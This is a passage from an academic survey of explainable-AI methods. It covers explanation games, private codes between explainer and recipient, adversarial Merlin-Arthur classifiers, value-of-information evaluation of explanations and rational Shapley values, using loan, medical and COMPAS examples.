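Watson and colleagues leave the choice to an ordering supplied by the user, which can rank factors by length, cost or any other preference. For the approved applicant, {income, savings} and {income, guarantor} are equally short and sufficient. If her guarantor is about to withdraw, she needs the first explanation. The model, the context and the threshold don't identify it as the better one, so someone who knows her situation has to supply the ordering.

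## Explanation as a game between explainer and recipient

If the applicant's guarantor is about to withdraw, she needs the explanation based on her savings. Another applicant with the same record who is about to spend her own savings needs the explanation based on the guarantor. Some researchers conclude that an explanation is correct only relative to its recipient, and they model the recipient as a player in a game.

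### Alice and Bob

Watson and Floridi (2020), in *The explanation game*, describe an idealised two-player game. Alice wants to know why a model made a particular prediction. Bob can run the model on any input and does everything he can to help her. He succeeds when she can predict for herself what the model would return for inputs close to the original one.

Alice has to say what outcome she expected or wanted instead. If a model reads a handwritten 1 as a 7, "there are no closed loops" explains why it did not answer 8, but that is no help to someone who wonders why it did not answer 1. She also chooses the units of the explanation, such as curves and edges instead of pixels. Finally, she states which actions are open to her, how much she values their possible results, and what she believes about the causes of the prediction. A round then runs as follows:

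1. Bob translates the model's inputs and outputs into the units Alice has chosen.
2. He fits a surrogate g to them, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum.
3. Alice asks what would have happened if things had been different, for example if the applicant had had no savings.
4. From the answers she forms her own picture, h, of how g behaves, and updates her beliefs about the causes.

Three criteria determine how good the explanation is. Accuracy is how closely g matches the original model. Simplicity is how closely h matches g, so it depends on what Alice can follow and not on the number of terms in a formula. Relevance is the expected utility of the best action open to her, given what she now believes. With a for an action, C for the cause of the prediction, E for the evidence from the round and u for her utility,

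$$\text{relevance}=\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(a,C)\mid E\,].$$

Bob could achieve perfect accuracy by writing out the complete formula of a hundred-layer neural network, but Alice would learn nothing from it. An explanation must also be relevant, as the example of a bank that lends to anyone who is white or wealthy shows. The bank refuses a poor black applicant and tells her that the reason was her finances. It is equally true and simple that she would have got the loan if she were white, and only that explanation gives her grounds to sue. If all four combinations of race and wealth are equally common, "the bank approves the wealthy" and "the bank approves white applicants" are each wrong about one combination in four. Watson and Floridi call this problem counterfactual eclipse. They knew of no method that explicitly took the user's interests into account, and Watson later built those interests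 into Shapley values in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021).

The two explanations in the loan example tie in the same way. "Approve if income is adequate and there are savings" gets one of the eight possible inputs wrong, and so does the version with a guarantor. Suppose that the applicant's guarantor is withdrawing. Finding another would lower her utility by 1, losing the loan would lower it by 10, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that her savings would be enough without one. With no explanation, she finds a new guarantor and ends up with a utility of −1. If she learns that income and savings are enough, she doesn't need to replace the guarantor and her utility is 0, so this explanation has a relevance of 0. The explanation that mentions the guarantor leaves her at −1. Her preferences and beliefs therefore determine which explanation to choose, whereas LENS needed a user to supply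 an ordering.

### What the best explanations can still lack

One explanation dominates another if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others. The explanations that nothing dominates form a Pareto frontier, where any gain on one criterion costs something on another. Watson and Floridi argue that play almost surely reaches this frontier under three conditions:

- The families of models available to Bob and Alice have finite VC dimension. This is a measure of flexibility, and keeping it finite ensures that the error on a sample approaches the true error as the sample grows.
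- Every what-if question has an answer that the available data can settle. Bob can answer questions about the model's own inputs by running it. He may be unable to answer questions about anything else, such as the effect of race on a model that uses postcodes.
- Alice updates her beliefs consistently and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

A round takes polynomial time if each of its steps does. The step most likely to take longer is Bob's translation, because he may have to search every subset of the features, as LENS does.

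Watson and Floridi concede that every explanation on the frontier may be too inaccurate, too complicated or too irrelevant for Alice to accept. Their measure of relevance also gives higher scores to explanations that lead her to expect a higher payoff, even if they are false. Suppose she sees a 50% chance that the bank refused her because of her race, and that suing would gain her 10 if she is right and cost her 4 if she is wrong. Suing then has an expected value of 3. If the bank ignored race, an accurate explanation would persuade her not to sue, which has a value of 0. That explanation would score lower than no explanation, even though it saved her from losing in court. A false explanation that blames race would score 10 and could stay on the frontier, because no accurate one is as relevant. Alice can exclude it only by setting a minimum standard of accuracy. The value of information avoids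 this problem by averaging over all the explanations she might have received.

Few people could state their beliefs and preferences in the form the game requires. Watson and Floridi reply that Alice may stand for a group of people working with software, and that she can try several values and compare the results. They also argue that the game doesn't make correctness a matter of taste, because Alice's inputs determine all three scores. This second reply seems right, since Alice can be wrong about the scores even though they are relative to her.

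### An explainer with something to hide

Some explainers want to help the recipient, but a bank with a discriminatory model has reason to be unhelpful. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) analyses this situation. In this account, people ask for an explanation when a result conflicts with what they believed about the model, either because they did not know that a feature mattered or because they were mistaken about a feature they knew about. An adequate explanation corrects the belief, and a fair one also reveals any prejudice that affected the person.

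A true explanation can still hide discrimination. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a non-white applicant who earns €50,000 and tells her that she would have got it if she earned €100,000. This may be true even if white applicants who earn €50,000 get loans. When several changes would each have reversed the decision, the bank can choose which one to mention.

In the games that Asher and colleagues define, the applicant asks questions and the bank has to give true answers, but it may pick the least helpful ones. How quickly she reaches a fair and adequate explanation depends on what she may ask:

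- If she can only request another counterfactual, the bank can make her go through all the irrelevant ones first, which takes exponential time in the worst case. A form with 20 yes-or-no fields already allows 1,350 ways of changing up to three of them.
- If she can also name particular features and ask what changing them would do, she can direct the search. The problem is still PLS-complete, which means that it is as hard as any in a large class of local search problems for which no generally fast method is known.
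- If she can challenge the bank by claiming that certain features should have been enough, the bank has to correct or complete her claim. The number of moves she needs then grows only in proportion to the size of the explanation.

For example, the applicant might claim that €50,000 is enough for a loan. The bank cannot simply deny this, because it is enough for some people, so it has to add the missing condition that the applicant be white.

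Asher and colleagues only sketch their proofs, and their result about challenges assumes much of the cooperation that a hostile bank would withhold. The comparison is still useful to anyone drafting a right to explanation, because a lender can evade applicants for a long time if it only has to give them some true explanation, but not if it has to answer their specific claims.

### Counting successful messages

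Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, study a simpler game whose outcome is easy to measure. A classifier C labels a text x. An explainer sees the text and the label, and sends a message m consisting of a few words from the text. A "layperson", who can be a human or a simple program, sees the message and guesses the label. The communication success rate (CSR) is the share of N texts for which the guess L(m) matches the classifier's label, whether or not that label is right:

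$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[L(m_n)=C(x_n)\bigr].$$

They first used a linear model as the layperson and trained a separate one for each explainer. One explainer chose words by the classifier's gradients. Another used erasure, which repeatedly deletes the word with the most attention and runs the classifier again. A third chose the words with the largest attention weights, which the network uses to weigh words against each other. The table gives the success rates in per cent for messages of 4 to 10 words, with all explainers explaining the same type of classifier.

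| Data set | Random words | Gradient | Erasure | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 69.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 67.3 | 86.3 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| AG News (topics of news articles) | 92.4 | 96.5 | 97.3 | 97.6 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 58.3 | 70.5 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 75.8 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 78.7 |

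Attention did best throughout, and gradients did worst among the real methods. But ten random words from a news article gave a rate of 92%, because almost any part of an article reveals its topic. In SNLI the layperson always saw the whole second sentence, which alone gave about 74%. A high rate can therefore reflect an easy task, and only the gain over a baseline measures the explainer's contribution. As messages got longer, the rate rose and then fell, because a layperson who gets the full text has no information about which words the classifier relied on.

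The methods ranked similarly when humans played the layperson. Treviso and Martins showed two annotators the selected words from 200 film reviews in shuffled order. The annotators' labels matched the classifier's 89% of the time with words chosen by attention or erasure, and 74% with words chosen by gradients.

Treviso and Martins claim only that the success rate measures how plausible an explanation is, not how faithful it is. Their next experiment suggests why this caution is necessary.

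### Private codes

Suppose the loan form also records a telephone number and a favourite colour, which the model ignores. An explainer could highlight the telephone number whenever the model approves and the colour whenever it refuses. A recipient who knew this code would guess every decision correctly, even though neither field affected the model. The recipient would only need to see which field was highlighted, whatever it contained. When researchers train an explainer and a recipient together to maximise their success rate, that objective does not rule out such a code.

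Treviso and Martins trained such a pair with several precautions. They barred the explainer from sending very common words and, by the end of training, hid the classifier's label from it most of the time. They also added a penalty that pushed the explainer to predict the classifier's internal state. On film reviews, with fewer than three words on average, the machine layperson matched the classifier 98.5% of the time and humans matched it 96.8% of the time. On SNLI, the machine layperson reached 93.5% but humans reached only 58.0%. These were the highest machine score and the lowest human score among the explainers for the same classifier.

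Success with a machine recipient did not carry over to people. A private code between the two programs would produce this gap, because people had no part in developing it. Treviso and Martins conclude only that the task requires more sophisticated explainers, and their results do not rule that out.

Testing with people exposes codes that they don't share, but misses the many that they do. For example, an explainer that has recognised a review as positive can send the word "wonderful" from it, and everyone will understand, even if the classifier relied on a different word. The 96.8% for film reviews therefore shows that people could understand the messages, but not that the messages described the classifier.

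### Adding an adversary

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, try to remove the advantage of private codes. In their example, pictures of boats and pictures of islands all contain both sea and sky. A helpful selector could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and a classifier that saw only the patch would label every picture correctly. They credit Yu and colleagues with noticing this problem, and Chang and colleagues with adding an adversary to prevent it.

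The game has three programs called Merlin, the helpful selector, Morgana, the adversarial selector, and Arthur, the classifier. Both selectors see the whole picture and can send Arthur only features that it contains. Arthur is not told which selector sent them and may answer "Don't know". If Arthur has learned to classify sky as "island", Morgana can cause an error by sending the sky from a picture of a boat. Training against such errors leads Arthur to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to send something that occurs in only one of the classes, such as part of the boat.

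Two error rates measure how well this works. The completeness error ε_c is the share of cases that Arthur fails to classify correctly from Merlin's features. The soundness error ε_s is the share in which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. Both are taken from whichever of the two classes is worse, and both can be measured on test data. They give a lower bound on the precision of Merlin's features. To find the precision, take a random case and the feature Merlin selects from it, then draw another case that contains the same feature. Precision is the probability that the two cases belong to the same class. It is the probability of sufficiency from the previous section, averaged over the selected features and with the true class in place of the prediction. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

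$$\text{precision}\ \ge\ (1-\epsilon_c)-\frac{\lambda}{(1-\epsilon_c)+\lambda/B},\qquad\text{where}\quad \lambda=\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}.$$

B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The relative success rate α measures how often Morgana succeeds relative to Merlin on cases that contain a feature either could use. If Morgana is a weak program, α is small and the bound guarantees little, because a low soundness error may only mean that Morgana searched poorly.

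The remaining quantity, κ, is the asymmetric feature correlation. For example, suppose two classes have seven pictures each. In the first, six pictures show one fish each, all different, and the seventh shows six different fruits. In the second, six pictures show one of those fruits each, and the seventh shows all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This works for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only in the two that show six objects. Yet each fish occurs once in each class, so a particular fish gives no information about the class. Here κ is 6, because the features that appear in six separate pictures in one class appear together in a single picture in the other.

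The bound depends strongly on κ. With both errors at 5% and B, α and κ all equal to 1, it guarantees a precision of 0.90. For two classes of equal size, a feature then carries at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify the class. If κ is 10, the guaranteed precision drops to 0.61 and the information to 0.03 bits. Nobody can currently confirm that κ is small for a real data set. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that, even where κ is large, Merlin would find it computationally hard to discover the features that exploit it.

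They tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, where enough images share a small group of pixels to estimate the precision directly. The estimate was always above the bound, only slightly when Merlin could send many pixels but by a lot when Merlin could send very few. This supports the assumption that κ and α are moderate, though only for small, simple images.

Their experiment on census records tests private codes more directly. They trained the system to accept only men, allowed Merlin to send one field per person, and penalised it for sending "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the system still discriminated by sex without showing it. When they added Morgana and required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to sending "sex" despite the penalty. A heavier penalty stopped this, but accuracy then fell to 45%, which means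 the system had stopped discriminating rather than hiding it again.

### Informative features and features the model used

The census result depends on which fields the records contain. Wäldchen and colleagues removed "marital status" and "relationship" because they correlate strongly with sex. If these fields were restored, Merlin could use them to convey sex, and no adversary could prevent this because the fields are informative. An auditor who saw them would still have to decide whether their use amounted to discrimination. The auditor would also need an adversary as powerful as the company's selector, because otherwise a low soundness error would prove little.

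The game has a greater limitation for models that already exist. Arthur's decision has to rest on the selected feature because he receives nothing else, whereas an ordinary loan model receives the whole form. Suppose such a model uses only income, and income and savings always go together in the records. An explainer that reports whether the applicant has savings lets the recipient predict every decision, and an adversary restricted to real records could never use savings to mislead anyone. Completeness and soundness are both perfect, even though the model ignores savings. An adversary can thus ensure that a message is informative about the decision, but establishing what the model used requires access to the model on other inputs, or a model built to receive only the message.

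### A game without a recipient

*Playing the Network Backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "game" in a different sense. Its framework describes methods that work back through a neural network from its output to its inputs, including gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the prediction among the neurons of each layer in turn. The two players are mathematical devices that move from neuron to neuron. In the version for gradients, play stops at an inactive neuron. At an active neuron, play continues to one of its inputs, with a probability proportional to the size of the connecting weight. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the other player.

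For example, a single neuron might output 2x₁ − 3x₂ when this is positive and 0 otherwise. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 the output is 1, so play continues. The absolute values of the weights sum to 5, so two fifths of the paths lead to x₁, and three fifths lead to x₂ and pass the turn to the opponent. Multiplying by 5 and counting the opponent's paths as negative gives scores of 2 and −3, which are the slopes of the function. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that the scores also equal the slopes for whole networks of such neurons, and that a second version of the game reproduces a family of LRP rules.

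Neither player sends a message or makes a decision, and the scores don't depend on whether anyone reads them. The framework also differs from Shapley's, which treats the features as players and divides a total among them. It is useful for comparing calculations. The distribution of paths distinguished trained networks from networks with randomised weights, even when their heat maps looked alike.

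Zimmermann and colleagues also derived a new variant of LRP. On an image network, it was better at placing the scores on the object in the picture than the other methods they tested. That criterion again relies on a viewer's expectations. For the network that detects cancer from a time stamp, a misleading map would do better on it than a faithful one.

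## Valuing an explanation by the decisions it improves

In Watson and Floridi's explanation game, an explanation can score well by making the recipient expect a better outcome, even if it is false. The value of information, an older measure from decision theory, avoids this problem. It compares how well a decision-maker does on average with and without seeing a signal before she acts, based on actual outcomes rather than the ones she expected.

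In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) apply this measure to explanations of machine-learning models. They criticize researchers for testing explanations for properties such as fidelity without asking how people will use them. In their view, an explanation is valuable only to the extent that it improves outcomes in a well-defined task.

### States, actions and signals

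A task in this framework has five parts:

- the state s, a fact that the decision-maker does not know when she acts, such as whether a patient has a disease
- the actions a that are open to her
- the utility u(a, s) of each action in each state
- the signal v, which is everything she sees before acting: the input, the model's prediction and perhaps an explanation
- the joint distribution of signals and states, which fixes how often each state goes with each signal

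The benchmark is an ideal Bayesian agent who knows all of this except the state. She works out the probability of each state from the signal and takes the action with the highest expected utility. With V for the kind of signal she receives, her average result with and without it is

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_v\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[\,u(a,s)\mid v\,]\Bigr],\qquad R_\varnothing=\max_a \mathbb{E}[\,u(a,s)\,].$$

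The value of information is the difference, R_V − R_∅. It is never negative for this agent, because she can always ignore the signal.

A signal has value only if it can change the decision-maker's action. In one of the paper's examples, a physician decides whether to perform an invasive biopsy. A biopsy has a utility of 0 if the patient has the disease and −100 if the patient is healthy, while forgoing it has a utility of −10. The biopsy is therefore worth doing only if the probability of disease is above 90%. The physician may learn a lot from an explanation that moves her estimate from 30% to 80%, but it has no value in this task because she would forgo the biopsy either way.

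### A decision with two possible rules

Suppose the approved applicant, who has adequate income, savings and a guarantor, wants to release her guarantor. She does not know which of two equally likely rules the lender uses: the loan rule, which requires income and either savings or a guarantor, or a stricter rule that requires income and a guarantor. She qualifies under both rules, so she cannot tell from her form and the decision which one the lender uses. Her utilities are as follows.

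| Action | Loan rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the guarantor | 1 | 0 |
| Keep the guarantor | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without an explanation, either action has an expected utility of 0.5. If an explanation identifies the rule, she drops the guarantor under the loan rule and gets 1, and keeps the guarantor under the stricter rule and gets 0.5. Her average is 0.75, so the explanation is worth 0.25. The statement "income counts in favour" is true under both rules, so it leaves the probabilities at one half and is worth nothing.

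An agent who knows how the lender computed the scores can infer the rule from quite different attributions. If the reference distribution sets each feature to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, the Shapley values of income, savings and the guarantor are 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12 under the loan rule, but 3/8, 0 and 3/8 under the stricter one. If the reference is an applicant with none of the three, they are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 under the loan rule, but 1/2, 0 and 1/2 under the stricter one. The scores differ between the two rules with either reference, so they are worth 0.25 in both cases, and we can't use the value of information to decide which reference is right.

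Scoring an explanation by how well an ideal agent decides with it does not rule out false explanations. If the lender always names the wrong rule, an ideal agent who knows this reverses the message and still averages 0.75. An applicant who takes the message literally keeps her guarantor when she doesn't need him and drops him when she does, so she averages 0.25, which is worse than having no explanation.

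### When an explanation adds nothing

Hullman and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from the input and the prediction does not help an ideal agent who already has both. She could have computed it herself, so seeing it cannot change her probabilities for the states. She therefore takes the same action and gets the same average utility.

The formal proof uses a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is a garbling of another if someone who has the second could produce the first from it, perhaps by adding noise, without knowing the state. As *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states the result, garbling cannot increase expected utility in any decision problem. The explanation is a garbling of the input and the prediction, so adding it to them cannot increase expected utility. Adding it cannot reduce expected utility either, because the agent can ignore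 it. The argument also covers methods with a random component, such as LIME, as long as the randomness is independent of the state.

LIME and SHAP also run the model on altered inputs, so they use more than one input and one prediction. This makes no difference if the model is fixed and the ideal agent knows it, because the input then determines the explanation. But the applicant does not know the model. Both rules approve her form, but the explanation differs between them, so she could not have computed it from the form and the approval, and the proposition does not apply. If she had known the rule, the explanation would have had no value to her either.

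Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, states the result more broadly. She argues that because explanations are functions of the model, no feature attribution can raise performance above the ceiling set by the model's information. This is right when the model is a known tool and the uncertainty is about a patient or a house. When the uncertainty is about the model, an explanation is informative because it is a function of the model. For example, the applicant's ceiling is 0.5 when she has her form and the decision, and 0.75 when she also has an explanation.

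### Why people may still benefit

People cannot process an input perfectly, so an explanation may help them even when it would be redundant for an ideal agent. Hullman and colleagues sketch two ways this could happen.

An explanation can help people who don't take in all the information in the input. A physician who overlooks part of an X-ray image may learn more from a short list of scores, even though the list contains less information than the image. An explanation can also help people who have sound beliefs but do not reliably choose the best action, because they can compare it with their own knowledge to judge whether the prediction is correct. For example, someone who knows that message headers have nothing to do with religion has reason to doubt the newsgroup classifier when the explanation highlights the word "Posting".

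Both routes require the person to know something about the subject. Someone who knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the state cannot tell whether the highlighted features make sense. She would need an explanation that directly describes the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

These sketches show how a benefit is possible, but Hullman and colleagues do not present evidence that people reason in these ways. They use the sketches to argue that researchers who propose an explanation method should also state how they expect people to use it.

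### Three values

The framework defines three quantities. Write X for the inputs, H for the judgements people make without the explanation, and B for people's average utility in an experiment. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{theoretic}}=R_X-R_\varnothing,\qquad \Delta_{\text{complementary}}=R_{X,H}-R_H,\qquad \Delta_{\text{behavioural}}=B_{\text{with}}-B_{\text{without}}.$$

The theoretic value is how much an ideal agent gains from seeing the inputs. If an explanation can only help people extract information from the inputs, this is the most they can extract. The human-complementary value is how much the inputs add for an ideal agent who already has people's judgements. The behavioural value is how much real people gain from the explanation, which researchers can estimate by giving it to only some participants.

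In a house-price example, knowing the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material improves an ideal agent's mean absolute percentage error by 24.2%. If she already has a person's estimate of the price, the same features improve it by only 9%. The person's estimate therefore captures much of the information in the features.

Hullman and colleagues recommend calculating the first two values before running an experiment. Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* explains that many studies find little benefit from explanations, which leaves readers unsure whether the explanations failed or the task left no room for improvement. If an ideal agent could do little better with the inputs than without them, the task is a poor test of any explanation.

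The behavioural value can be negative, since explanations can mislead people. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by always taking the single action that is best overall, and the explanation also corrects this shortfall.

For a given task and set of inputs, the theoretic and complementary values are the same for a careful attribution and a random one, because neither value depends on the explanation's content. They can show that a task is worth studying, but only the behavioural value can be used to rank two explanations.

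For texts and images, the ideal agent's performance is also hard to estimate. Each text usually occurs only once in the data, so an agent who knew the data would have memorised every answer. Hullman and colleagues therefore group similar inputs and treat each group as a single signal. They split the data in two and learn the probabilities from one half. In most of their tasks, they accept a grouping only if the agent does less than 0.01 better on that half than on the other. The estimate of the ideal agent's performance depends partly on the grouping.

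### Heatmaps of random words

The ICML 2026 version of *Explanations are a Means to an End* applies the three values to earlier experiments. In one, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), participants judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive, with help from a model that was right about 87% of the time. Some saw a heatmap that highlighted important words, some saw similar reviews as examples, and others saw a heatmap that highlighted the same number of words at random. The utility was 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, so the behavioural value is the gain in accuracy.

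| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Examples | 0.08 | – |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The main text of the reanalysis calls the first kind of heatmap LIME, but an appendix describes it as the ten words with the largest weights in a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. This discrepancy matters little for the comparison with random words. The random heatmaps produced about 70% of the gain, although they contained no information about which words the model relied on. The intervals for the two kinds of heatmap overlap, so the true difference could be smaller or larger than 0.03.

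This is probably because any highlighting makes people more willing to follow the model. Lai and Tan found that random heatmaps significantly increased participants' trust in the model's predictions, though real ones increased it more. Suppose a reader is right about 60% of reviews by herself, the model is right about 87%, and the highlighting gets her to adopt the model's answer on a random quarter of them. Her accuracy rises by 0.25 × (0.87 − 0.60), or about 7 percentage points, although she has learned nothing about how the model works. If the model were right only half the time, the same heatmaps would lower her accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

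A second data set supports the same conclusion. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave participants a model that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the model's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Hullman and colleagues reanalyzed the study's task of judging whether reviews were positive or negative, and found that the gains from explanations were near zero. We should expect this if explanations mainly increase acceptance, because replacing one's own answer with an equally accurate one makes no difference on average.

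Defining a correct attribution as one that improves decisions would make the random heatmaps mostly correct. It would also make them incorrect if the lender, hospital or website switched to a less accurate model, even if the highlighted words stayed the same. A better measure is how much more an attribution improves decisions than a random one of the same form, which here is about 0.03. This difference is only indirect evidence that the highlights describe the model, because the real heatmaps may just have looked more convincing.

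### Auditing a model with unknown training data

Hullman and colleagues also set up their own experiment on a newer kind of explanation, features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to name. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic comments, and assigned each test prompt to one of the two at random. The auditor saw the prompt, the model's continuation and up to five features, and had to decide which kind of training the model had received.

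The experiment had no human participants. Qwen3-14B, a language model, wrote the descriptions of the features and made the decisions both with and without the features. The "behavioural" value therefore measures how a language model responds to extra text in its prompt. Only the prompt with the features opened by giving Qwen3-14B the role of a "model security analyst", which could explain part of any difference between the two conditions.

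The audit also raises the same question as the two lending rules, because the unknown state is the model itself. The prompts were assigned at random, so a prompt alone contains no information about which model continued it. The continuation does, and the autoencoder features may too if they come from the internal activity of the model that wrote it. In that case an auditor could not have worked out the features from the prompt and the continuation, so the proposition does not apply. If the features instead came from one fixed model that processed every prompt, they would depend only on the prompt and would be worthless to an ideal agent.

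The estimation method hides this distinction. It first groups the explanations, then groups the inputs separately within each combination of explanation group and prediction, so an input's group reveals which kind of explanation came with it. If the explanation contains information about the model, the method counts that information as coming from the input, which makes the proposition true by construction. The resulting ceiling is not a ceiling for an auditor who sees only the prompt and the continuation, and it can change with the explanations included in the study.

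### Evidence from many experiments

Hullman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on this question.

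The average combines two opposite results. The combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better than people, but better than people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. An explanation that helped people judge this could be valuable, but one that only made them trust the AI more would help when the AI is better and could do harm when people are better.

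*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an automated update by the same researchers that covers generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. This time explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The analysis is exploratory, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, so it does not show that explanations caused the larger gains. Generative systems also often give explanations in prose, so the result may not apply to lists of feature scores.

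A null result across many tasks does not show that explanations are useless in all of them, and Hullman and colleagues note that some of these tasks may have given explanations little chance to help. But researchers can no longer assume that adding an attribution will improve decisions.

### Letting the decision choose the reference

Hullman and colleagues start with an explanation and ask what it is worth. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, starts with the decision and uses it to choose the explanation. The user's beliefs and utilities determine the reference distribution for the Shapley values, which works as follows:

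1. The user proposes several comparison groups, specifying the outcome of interest, which features to hold fixed and how the others may vary.
2. The program computes Shapley values for the user's case against each group.
3. For each list of scores, the user updates her beliefs and finds the expected utility of her best action.
4. She keeps the list for which this is highest.

Watson's example is Ruth, an imaginary loan applicant. The model gives her a 73% chance of success, just short of the 74% she needs for approval. The average for all applicants is 70%, so ordinary Shapley values would explain why she did slightly better than average, which is no use to someone who has been refused. Watson instead compares her with successful applicants of similar background. In log-odds, the requested duration of her loan scores −0.115 and the amount +0.061, which suggests asking for a shorter loan rather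 than a smaller one. Her age has an even lower score, −0.168, but she can't change that.

Two people with identical records can also receive different explanations. In Watson's example, a model predicts the same progression of diabetes for two patients, Bert and Ernie. Bert could tolerate a low-fat diet and Ernie a low-carbohydrate diet. Body mass index scores 95 and blood pressure 29 in Bert's explanation, compared with 43 and 67 in Ernie's. Each explanation points to a change that the patient would be willing to make.

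Watson adds a rationality axiom to the usual axioms for Shapley values. It requires that no other comparison group gives the user a higher expected reward. He claims his method is the only additive one that satisfies all the axioms, provided at least one suitable case exists. The scores may still not be unique. For the applicant who wants to release her guarantor, both references discussed above identify the lender's rule and lead to the same choice, so they have the same expected reward even though they give different scores.

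Like relevance in the explanation game, the criterion has the weakness that it rewards an explanation for making the user more optimistic. One of Watson's examples is a young Black defendant who received a high score from COMPAS, a system that estimates the risk of reoffending. Suing its makers would be worth 5 to him if the system is biased and −1 if it is not. Watson prefers the rational Shapley values because they make bias seem more likely and so increase the expected reward from suing. But the defendant starts with a probability of bias of one half, which already gives suing an expected reward of 2. Raising the probability to 80% would increase this to 3.8 without changing his decision. An explanation could improve the decision only if it might have lowered the probability below 1/6, where not suing would be better.

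Watson anticipates the objection that users could search for a comparison group that confirms what they want to believe. He replies that there may be no suitable cases, that results based on very few cases will be unstable, and that users must state their choices openly. These safeguards are sensible, but the method still selects the list with the highest expected reward, so a user who tries many groups will tend to end up with one that supports what she hoped to find.

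### Beyond a single task

All these calculations require someone to specify the task. Hullman (2024) argues in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* that many experiments define the task too loosely to be informative. In her later post on decision theory, she points out that researchers often tell participants one scoring rule, or none, and then evaluate them by another, so a participant who responds optimally to the stated rule can look irrational.

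Sometimes an explanation shows that the researcher has chosen the wrong utility. A commenter on Hullman's blog imagines an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the department mistreats women. Some students might then choose physics out of indignation and do worse by the counsellor's measure of regret, even though they learned something important about their decision from the explanation. Hullman agrees that a fuller account would have to cover such cases, and the paper concedes that past data or a fixed utility may be a poor guide for some decisions.

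Even a well-specified value applies only to one task and one set of payoffs. Identifying the lender's rule is worth 0.25 to the applicant who wants to release her guarantor. It is worth nothing if she wants to spend her savings instead, because both rules would still approve her. In the guarantor decision, if keeping the guarantor were worth 0.9 rather than 0.5, identifying the rule would be worth only 0.05.

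Hullman and colleagues propose a way to compare signals across tasks when the state has two possible values. Every such task combines simple choices in which the decision-maker switches actions at some threshold probability. If one signal is at least as good as another at every threshold, it is at least as good in every task. They also suggest reporting a signal's lowest value over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Taken literally, this is always zero, because someone with a threshold of 0 or 1 gains nothing from switching, whatever she learns. Evaluators would have to restrict the range to thresholds that real users might have.

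Many pairs of signals have no ranking that holds for every task. One explanation might reveal whether a lender considers savings, and another whether it considers age. Neither is a garbling of the other, so each can be better for some decision. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) notes that economists have obtained more complete rankings by comparing signals only on particular families of decisions. A general ranking of attribution methods by usefulness would need the same restriction.

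Finally, an explanation can lead a person to the right decision even if it describes the model incorrectly. Suppose the loan rule applies, but an unexpected bill will wipe out the applicant's savings before the lender reviews her case. The lender tells her that she must have a guarantor. This is false, because savings would also be enough, but she believes it and keeps her guarantor. When the lender reviews her case, she keeps the loan only because she still has the guarantor.

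## What the model's function depends on

The lender's claim that the applicant must have a guarantor helped her, but it was false as a description of the model. A third definition of correctness also judges attributions by the model's function alone. Its basic requirement is a score of zero for any feature the function ignores. Suppose the loan form also records a favourite colour, and changing the colour never changes the decision. Any nonzero score for colour is then an error, even if colour predicts approval in the lender's records.

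This test does not require a recipient, utilities or a reference distribution. If two inputs differ only in colour and get different outputs, the function depends on colour. Proving that the function does not depend on colour is harder, because it requires checking every combination of the other features or reasoning from the model's formula.

### Irrelevant everywhere, nearby or at one point

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define three versions of functional irrelevance, alongside statistical, risk-based and causal versions that concern more than the function. Write x₋ⱼ for the input without feature j. For a function f, feature j is

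- globally irrelevant if some function g gives f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every input x
- locally irrelevant at x if some g does this for every input in a small region around x
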